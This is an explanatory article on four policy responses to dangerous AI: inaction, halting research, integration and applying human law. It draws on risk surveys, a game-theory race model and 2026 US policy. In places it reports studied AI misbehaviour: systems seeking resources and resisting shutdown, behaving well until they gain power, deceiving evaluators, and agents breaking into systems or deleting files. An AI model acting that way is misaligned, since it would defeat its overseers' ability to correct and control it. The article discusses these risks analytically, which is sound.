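# Responding to Dangerous AI: Doing Nothing, Halting Research, Integrating Machines into Society, and Applying Human Law to Them

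## What is the danger, and what are the four responses?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may do harm on a very large scale. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many responses, and much of the debate concerns four of them. Governments can do nothing, which means adopting no new policy aimed at the danger and leaving existing law to apply. They can halt research, either temporarily (a pause) or indefinitely (a ban). They can integrate AI systems into society by giving them a regular place in the economy and its institutions, so that following the rules serves the systems' goals. Or they can apply human law to AI systems, holding them to the rules that already bind people.

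Most of these ideas are older than the systems they concern. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) collected and assessed them in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey that the journal *Physica Scripta* put online in December 2014. Sotala (2013) had announced an earlier version in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, describing it as the first comprehensive survey of the field. That version was 82 pages long and had over 250 references.

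### The basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across most intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but cannot draft a lease is narrow AI. A system that could do both, and could then learn bookkeeping without being redesigned, would be AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy divide AI into these two categories for simplicity and do not assume that the real boundary is sharp.

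Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A single system would, for example, be better at physics than the leading physicists and better at negotiation than the leading diplomats. Most writers define the term no more precisely than this.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and a system that does not do so is misaligned. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy (2012) gives the example of a superintelligent machine ordered to make all people happy. It might surgically fix smiles on their faces, or kill everyone, since no unhappy person would then remain. Yampolskiy attributed such behavior to a lack of common sense. The later survey instead attributes the problem to a difference in values, since a clever enough machine could understand what people value without sharing it, much as people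 can understand their opponents and still disagree with them.

Takeoff is the rise from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A soft takeoff lasts years, long enough for a legislature to watch one generation of machines at work before the next arrives. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, so a system that matched its engineers in March might be out of anyone's control by May. The AI researchers Bugaj and Goertzel used "hard" to mean months or less, but Sotala and Yampolskiy also included takeoffs of a few years, because even that might be too short for society to react. So when Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that a response would fail in a hard takeoff, they are also ruling it out for some fairly slow ones.

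In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. Each new system is a better designer than the last, so it finishes its own successor sooner.

How fast such a loop could run depends on how much human work remains in it. Suppose that human work makes up a share *h* of the development effort and that machines do the rest in no time at all. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a job, then limits the overall speed-up to 1/*h*. That is twice the old pace when *h* is one half, and a hundred times the old pace when *h* is one per cent. Sotala and Yampolskiy took a warning from this: progress may look tame while people still do half the work, and then leap as the last human tasks disappear. (They put the leap from one half to one per cent at ninety-nine times. The formula gives fifty, which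 hardly weakens the point.)

### Two routes to catastrophe

Sotala and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill ten million people or more, and an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction. They describe two ways AGI might create either risk.

Machines could gain influence gradually through ordinary business decisions. An employer replaces a worker once a machine does the job about as well for less money. AGI would make this cheaper, because one system could learn many jobs without costly re-engineering. As machines take over more jobs, the remaining human jobs become the bottleneck, which increases the reward for automating them too. Machines can gain influence without a seat on the board, because a company depends just as heavily on machines that do its many small daily tasks. After enough years, people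 might find the machines very hard to replace, even if the machines had stopped serving them.

The sudden route is a jump in the number of machines or in their ability. Owners can copy software cheaply onto any computer able to run it. If computers are already much more powerful than the first AGI requires when someone writes it, owners will be able to run thousands or millions of copies at once. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this situation a hardware overhang. The estimates they cite for the human brain range from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached about 10^16, though the two figures use different units and nobody can convert reliably between them. Ability could jump if machines designed faster chips and then ran on them, so that each round of design took less time than the last. It could also jump if machines improved their software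 through the recursive loop described above, a case the literature calls an intelligence explosion.

The argument that a powerful AI would be dangerous depends on its goals as well as its power, but does not assume malice. The survey follows Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal. Even a system with an innocent aim would therefore have reason to acquire money and computers and to resist shutdown. Designers also cannot simply write down a safe aim, because people have many values, and a machine that respected most of them might still produce a world that people would find unbearable.

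Several economists and engineers have doubted parts of this. The economist Robin Hanson thinks AGI might make the economy double in months rather than years, but he expects something more like the Industrial Revolution than a disaster. J. Storrs Hall argued that a lone machine would do better to specialise and trade than to spend its resources improving itself, although he acknowledged that a community of trading machines could leave people behind.

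A gradual change gives a government time to correct its mistakes, but there may never be an event alarming enough to make it act. A sudden jump would cause alarm, but leave little time to act. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that a gradual change could turn into a sudden one, for example if ten quiet years created false confidence and a hardware breakthrough then set off a hard takeoff.

### How earlier writers sorted the responses

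In an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, the writer Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines. He also supposed that machines would always need people to help them reproduce, so he had raised both outright prohibition and a hopeful kind of coexistence before anyone had built a computer.

Yampolskiy sorted most of the responses proposed by 2012 into four categories. Prevention of development covers bans on research and limits on processor power. Restricted deployment means building the machine but confining it, for instance as an "oracle" that only answers questions. Incorporation into society relies on law, economic interest and even upbringing to make machines behave. Self-monitoring builds the restraint into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics or Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI", a design whose overriding goal would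 be the good of humanity. Yampolskiy grouped the rest as "indirect solutions", which include merging with the machines and trusting to luck.

The later survey treats confinement and built-in restraint separately, as matters of technical design. It divides proposals for action by society at large into five groups: do nothing, integrate with society, regulate research, enhance human capabilities, and relinquish the technology. The four responses correspond to the two lists as follows.

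| Response | Family in the 2012 paper | Category in the 2014 survey | Verdict of the 2014 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Indirect solutions | Do nothing | Reasonable only for someone confident of at least one of four beliefs |
| Halting research | Prevention of development | Relinquish technology; also the bans within "regulate research" | Relinquishment not viable; regulation supported in general |
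| Integration | Incorporation into society | Integrate with society | Works only with safe AGI and a soft takeoff |
| Applying human law | Incorporation into society | "Legal and economic controls", a part of integration | No separate verdict |

Halting research falls under two of the survey's categories, relinquishment and regulation. Sotala and Yampolskiy reject relinquishment, which means giving up AGI for good, because they know of no case in which the world permanently abandoned a technology with so many uses. They favour regulation because they count an arms race among the worst outcomes, but they do not settle on a form. One scheme they review is a treaty under which states would temporarily prohibit research once a body of experts found a reasonable level of concern. That pause would also be a halt, so their rejection of relinquishment does not rule out halting research temporarily.

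Their condition on integration follows from the need for someone to stop machines that refuse to cooperate. Once machines are far more capable than people, only other machines could do this, and those would already have to be safe. A hard takeoff would leave no time to set this up.

Enhancing human capabilities is not one of the four responses. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought its most promising form, copying human minds onto computers, might allow more time for other measures but would probably not be enough by itself.

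Two years earlier, Yampolskiy had been harsher. He wrote that a ban would have to be global and enforceable, but that there is no world government to pass or enforce it, and one rogue scientist could break even a global ban. He thought incorporating machines into society would be easy but of little use, because any even slightly intelligent machine would find the loopholes in human law at least as well as people do. He had more hope for confinement as a way to gain time. He thought giving a machine a lasting desire to treat people well was very likely to work, but that nobody knew how to do it.

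Both works present technical research as the source of a lasting answer, and Sotala and Yampolskiy say outright that research into safe AGI should be the primary solution. This is probably part of why they judge the social responses so harshly. A measure that cannot end the risk may still lower or postpone it, and a government might reasonably settle for that.

Applying human law began as a form of integration. In a 2009 blog post, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. ("Robot" in this older literature can mean any autonomous machine, including software without a body.) A retiree has few skills to sell and cares mostly that the locals respect property. Hanson expected people to prosper if the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law that the robots used among themselves.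 His proposal therefore assumes a society of machines that have dealings with one another to protect.

Human law can also apply to AI without machines being integrated into society. A court can order a company to pay for damage done by its software, even if the software owns nothing and doesn't care about the result. People who agree about the company's liability may well disagree about whether the machine itself could be a party to the case. Someone can want existing law to cover AI while opposing any regular place for machines in economic life, so applying human law is now a separate position.

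### How far AI had come by late 2026

The most quoted measurements come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its "50% time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. This is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. They found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the time METR revised its chart in November 2026, the doubling time had fallen to about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On 5 November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most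 of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People still directed the work. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Other evidence from the same month points to slower progress outside the benchmarks. METR's update of 20 November included a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research at those companies than the charts suggest. Some safety researchers nevertheless fear a disaster within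 months, an outlier view even among their colleagues, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, have done real damage, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A doubled pace of development, roughly what the formula 1/*h* gives while people still do half the work, is equally consistent with an approaching leap and a long plateau.

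### What to ask of each response

Doing nothing is safe if the danger is remote or small, while integrating machines into society depends on a soft takeoff.

Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that making some AGIs safe is not enough, so a response has to cover nearly all developers or protect people from those it doesn't cover. A liability rule binds only firms within a court's jurisdiction, and a ban may fail if a single capable state doesn't join.

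It also matters how a response might fail and whether anyone would notice. A halt could fail if some developers continued their research in secret and took the lead. Under integration, a machine with the wrong goals might behave well for years while people came to trust it.

The last question is whether people can undo a mistake. A government can lift a pause that proves needless, although it cannot recover the benefits lost in the meantime. Withdrawing machines that prove dangerous may be much harder, because by then they may run essential services.

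## When would doing nothing be the right choice?

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that anyone who completely ignores the risk from AGI must be confident of at least one of four claims: AGI is very remote, it carries no major risk, nobody can do much useful work on the problem yet, or it would not matter if AGI destroyed humanity.

This test is a little too strict, because a person can be unsure of each belief and still think that at least one of them probably holds. Suppose, for illustration, that someone cares about human survival and sees a 60% chance that AGI is remote. They see a 50% chance that it would be harmless if it came soon, and a 50% chance that nobody could usefully prepare if it came soon and was dangerous. The chance that preparation is both needed and useful is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Whether that justifies acting depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much acting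 would cost. Earlier in the same discussion, Sotala and Yampolskiy allow that doing nothing could be reasonable if the proposals seemed too expensive, but their final list omits cost, which is the subject of much of the later argument for restraint.

### The four beliefs

Sotala and Yampolskiy list the computer scientists Gordon Bell and Gordon Moore and the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker among the distinguished people who have thought AGI a remote prospect. The philosophers Alfred Nordmann and Daniel Dennett also objected to the discussion itself. Nordmann held that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on unlikely futures. Dennett called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts from more immediate threats.

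Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that experts disagree too widely for anyone to be sure when AGI will arrive. Forecasters improve when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts a date forty years off doesn't get that feedback. This undercuts confidence that AGI is near as much as confidence that it is far. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, answers the objection about attention in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He writes that nobody tells campaigners to stop talking about climate change for the sake of the debate on child labour, and that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones both want public oversight of AI.

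Confidence that AGI is far off has become harder to defend. Bengio recalls that before ChatGPT was released, most AI researchers, including him, expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away. Since then, METR has measured models completing increasingly long tasks, although Naam's evidence from real research suggests that these measurements overstate the models' abilities.

Some of the remaining disagreement over timelines arises because people are predicting different things. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put a 95% chance on "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defines parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's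 large economic effects to take decades. A model could pass every such exam in 2030 while hospitals and law firms took until 2050 to reorganise around it, so a forecaster with a short timeline and one with a long timeline may expect much the same events.

People have given several reasons for believing that AGI carries no major risk. Joanna Bryson argued that the dangers would be no worse than those of other technologies. Blay Whitby observed that the most intelligent people have not historically tended to gain the most authority, and saw no particular reason for an AGI to act against people. The physicist David Deutsch doubted that superintelligence is possible, because human minds can already reason about anything and a computer could at best speed up the work. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that a machine could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. It could think twice as fast,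 or its copies could coordinate better than people do. It also does not need hostile motives, for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave.

The incidents of 2026 are only partly relevant to this belief. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses an incident in May at RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Both came to light after the Hugging Face case, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. But none of these incidents came close to the ten million deaths in the survey's definition of a catastrophe. They make it hard to call AI agents harmless, but they don't disprove Bryson's claim that AI is no worse than other technologies.

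The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner held a moderate version of the third belief, that it is too early to do useful work. He thought that dedicated efforts could wait while people gathered information. Later work would also fit the technology better, because researchers would know what AGI looked like. Sotala and Yampolskiy counter with Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that early research might show whole classes of AGI design to be unsafe before companies have invested heavily in them. The dispute is now largely over for technical research, though some still argue that it is too early to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are far from alarmist, describe tests for deception as a standard part of evaluating powerful models.

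Very few people have defended the view that human extinction would not matter. Eric Dietrich argued that people harm other species and have evolved to harm one another, so replacing them with machines that kept only humanity's better side would be no loss. Hugo de Garis thought that the fate of one planet is irrelevant on a cosmic scale, and that more intelligent beings would be better successors. Nick Bostrom made the main reply, which is that intelligence can exist without value. A civilization of brilliant machines might lack consciousness, friendship, humour and nearly everything else that people care about. No experiment could settle this question. The view is a poor basis for public policy in any case, since a government acting on it would be gambling with the lives of citizens who overwhelmingly reject it.

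### The asteroid comparison

Sotala and Yampolskiy compare AGI with asteroid impacts. Many models suggest that an asteroid able to threaten civilization hits the Earth at most once every 500,000 years, though some allow for a rate as high as one per 100,000 years. The chance of such an impact in any one century is therefore about 0.02% at the lower rate and 0.1% at the higher one, yet scientists still consider the prevention of impacts worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the chance of AGI within a century is considerably higher than 0.1%, with a reasonable chance of a hard takeoff to follow, and conclude that AGI is at the very least worth studying too.

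Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing harm on the level of extinction, fifty times the higher asteroid figure.

However, astronomers can estimate the rate of impacts from physical evidence, whereas the 5% is a summary of opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such opinions have no sound basis because there is no record of similar events, there is no precise model to calculate from, and individual estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore reject the usual method of multiplying the size of a disaster by its probability. Bengio concedes that the figures cannot be the only basis for policy, but he thinks they are informative, much as economists' long-term predictions are.

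Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it may turn out to be zero, and they place catastrophic misalignment in that class. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, so the 2% reflected only the astronomers' ignorance, which further observation removed. But the astronomers could rule out the collision only because they kept looking. Even on the sceptical reading, the comparison supports paying for research and observation, though it does not show that a government should restrict anybody.

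### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most developed modern case for restraint. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. A normal technology can still be a major one, since they count electricity and the internet as normal.

Their argument depends on how long a new AI method takes to affect the world. After researchers invent the method, companies must build products from it, people and firms must decide to use them, and industries must change their habits before the effects become large. Each step can happen only so fast. Factory owners who bought electric motors saw little benefit until they redesigned their factories around the production line, and electricity didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station.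 Generative AI (software that writes text or makes images) may be following a similar path. A study found that 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further wherever mistakes can cause serious harm. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. Failures like this make hospitals careful about the next tool.

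Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to catch misaligned systems. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. A cleverer system, however, might behave well until it had gained power. They acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on by using AI and by examining a model's internal workings.

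They therefore prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on releasing models for anyone to download. Resilience means making society better able to absorb harm from any source. For instance, they would rely on better email filters and browser warnings to counter AI-written phishing, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already too widespread to contain, and that restrictions would leave the world dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw could affect everyone at once.

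Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to refrain from limiting how models are built and released, but also to fund research on risks, require reports of incidents and protect whistleblowers. They support new rules where new dangers appear, such as the automatic halts to trading that regulators introduced after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labour market but not of risk. He argued that AI is abnormal because its abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this may justify extraordinary measures, including bans on selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible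 for it, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck to control, as nuclear nonproliferation had with enriched uranium, and that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most.

In the same essay, they concede that an attacker does not have to wait for slow diffusion. A hospital may take ten years to adopt AI, but a criminal can use it against the hospital on the day it is released. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. They cite automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed unaided people for years and have mostly helped defenders. They also admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at risk.

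Slow diffusion is also less reassuring when AI companies use their own models for research. A laboratory can use a new model immediately, without having to persuade cautious customers, and METR's report on Anthropic suggests that this has already sped up development there. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI in the world, so faster progress in the laboratory matters less. That may be right for job losses, but it is harder to accept for an AI agent that can reach other people's computers from inside the company that built it.

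Other critics object to the reasoning from history. In the blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about work in 2035, but argues that a gradual start does not show that AI will resemble past technologies later. The post still accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because a country that slowed its own defences would be exposed to opponents who did not. A legal review in Jotwell, a journal of recommended scholarship, points out that the argument does not affect laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

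Resilience also needs a capable government. Kapoor and Narayanan write that lawmakers must allocate money and agencies must work together, and that the United States has so far done little of either. A government that declines to restrict AI models but fails to strengthen its hospitals and power grids has followed only the part of their advice that costs less.

### The case for waiting

A government might accept that AI is dangerous and still wait, because early rules may not fit the technology they end up governing. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that classes all of insurance as "high-risk", which puts a program that reads scanned forms in the same category as one that decides claims. Another of their examples is a law that divides decisions only into "fully automated" and "not fully automated", which gives companies no reason to invent better forms of partial supervision.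 Once such categories are in law, businesses organize themselves around them.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and several of the state's members of Congress made a related argument against SB 1047, a state bill on AI safety, arguing that it addressed harms nobody had yet observed. Newsom vetoed the bill. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes these politicians and criticises this kind of argument.

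Waiting for evidence runs into a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but does not know what effects it will have. Once the effects are plain, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Social media fits this description well. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers still dispute how much harm it does, and that regulators have been slow to act.

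Bengio adds that legislation, regulatory agencies and treaties take years or even decades to set up, so a government that waits for proof must then wait again while these are set up. He agrees that rigid rules would fail, but thinks legislators can state general principles and let an agency adapt them, as the US aviation regulator does.

Waiting makes sense when the early harms are visible and small enough to survive, as in the flash crash, when markets recovered and regulators could study what had happened. It makes much less sense in a hard takeoff, or wherever the first clear evidence would be a catastrophe. Because nobody knows which situation applies, some lawyers recommend preparing to act without yet deciding what to do. *Radical Optionality* argues that uncertainty makes delay tempting but that delay has its own risks. In LawAI's summary, the case for keeping options open needs only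 a few assumptions, including a real possibility within ten years of AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution and deep uncertainty about what it will be able to do. Incident reporting fits this approach and is also on Narayanan and Kapoor's list of measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be.

### Inaction as United States policy

The US federal government has come closer to doing nothing than either side of that debate recommends. By December 2026 it had no comprehensive AI law and had repeatedly tried to stop the states from making their own. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. An administration that wants to preempt the states without setting its own rules goes further than inaction, because it would also remove the states' policies.

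In 2025 Congress considered the broadest version, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

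In July the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to do this and that the president cannot abolish state laws either (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). None of these measures was a statute, and many states kept legislating.

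One of Trump's two main reasons for his position is rivalry with China. On 13 September 2026, soon after several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace, he said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen, according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He accepted that some regulation may be necessary but did not specify any. He also argued that winning would help with the risks, as AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports.

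His other reason is growth. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI was producing extraordinary prosperity and that his government would not let anyone "stifle" it. Reports differ on whether he opposed any "robust" regulation (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*) or "globalist" regulation (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The second version would leave room for strong domestic rules. In the same speech, he called AI "almost completely good" and said that people must manage its "bad elements" carefully.

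The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, has quantified the growth argument, estimating that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. This includes about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Regulation can also speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the use of small drones in the United States grew quickly after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016. Even a correct estimate of the benefits settles little by itself because, as Bengio argues, a government has to weigh them against the chance of an irreversible loss.

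The argument from competition with China is harder to dismiss. If slowing down in the United States let an authoritarian government gain a decisive military advantage, caution could do great harm, and Bengio calls the choice a "tragic dilemma". But he points out that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, including the one that won the race. Much regulation would also hardly affect the leading models, which are the ones this argument is about. Requiring hospitals to test diagnostic software, for example, does not slow down a laboratory training its next model. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a country with lax safety rules suffers most of the resulting accidents itself, so rivalry gives it little reason to be careless.

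The administration has not followed its hands-off principle consistently either. It readily regulates AI to hold China back, but leaves safety at home mostly to the companies. Days before the Shenzhen speech, the Commerce Department introduced a rule that would require data centres in five countries to obtain a US licence before giving Chinese customers access to advanced AI chips. In October Trump had created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on keeping America in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The government also has a voluntary accord with the largest AI companies.

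The main attempt in Congress to replace this arrangement is the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an early draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" at a debate described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). By METR's figures, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 500-fold in three years if it doubles every four months, or about 35-fold at the older rate of doubling every seven months.

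The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

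## Will developers slow down without being forced to?

If governments do nothing, safety depends largely on the companies that build AI. A company that spends a month on precautions may fall a month behind a rival. But companies also need to keep their staff, customers and reputations, and in 2026 two of the leading developers slowed parts of their work though no law required it.

### The race model

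Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to show how competition can lead sensible people to take large risks. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
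3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so precautions cost speed.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 10, teams usually differ so much in ability that a team gains little by dropping its precautions, but if it is 0.1, the most reckless team nearly always wins.

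The last variable is enmity, *e*. A team values its own successful AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's successful AI at 1 − *e*. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both start at complete safety and neither knows how capable either team is. Each then has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises to 51%, a gain worth 0.01. It also takes on a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, a loss of only 0.005. The team therefore makes the cut, and its rival reasons the same way. Once both reach a safety level of 0.5, neither gains from cutting further,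 because winning with an AI that fails half the time is worth half as much. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed at complete safety. The general solution is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1.

The risk of disaster can rise when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the two capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. If each team knows only its own, each chooses a safety level of half its capability, so the stronger team wins with 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If both teams know both numbers, the stronger team can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, which is its lead divided by the enmity. If it were any more cautious, the weaker team could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. The chance of disaster is then 80%.

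Averaging over all possible capabilities, with *µ* still at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

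Extra teams usually add danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *µ* = 10 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Teams are always safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own, but when enmity is low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams merge, build trust or agree on common aims.

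They acknowledge that the model is simple. All teams have the same enmity towards one another, and they choose their safety levels at the same time instead of reacting over time. There is also only one race, whereas real companies release several AI models a year and can learn from small accidents. A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum post about the model, proposed adding a government regulator and noted that some safety measures make a product work better, which gives teams a reason to invest in them even in a race. These omissions probably make the model too gloomy about everyday failures, such as an agent that deletes its customer's files. But the model also assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger it is accepting, which makes it too hopeful, because a team that underestimated the danger would cut its precautions further.

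### What pushes companies towards caution

A company's safety staff can sometimes delay a product. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei was then closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, he delayed the release by almost a week for tests, a decision he called painful. The tests showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, and Anthropic released it.

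Staff have less influence over the pace of the whole field. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. Employees might prefer to ask the government because, in the race model, a company that slows down alone loses its lead, while a rule for everyone leaves the order of the teams unchanged.

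Liability and reputation discourage recklessness because a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes, or to lose customers over it, has a reason to consider harm to outsiders. The race model leaves out that harm. But neither threat grows in proportion to the danger, because no company could pay for a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, calls liability a vital tool but thinks it is not enough on its own.

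Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the stronger claim that competition itself can spread good practice, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

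There is some independent evidence that safety practices spread between companies. Anthropic published the first company framework for managing catastrophic AI risks in 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. Fear of regulation may have encouraged these companies as much as competition for staff did.

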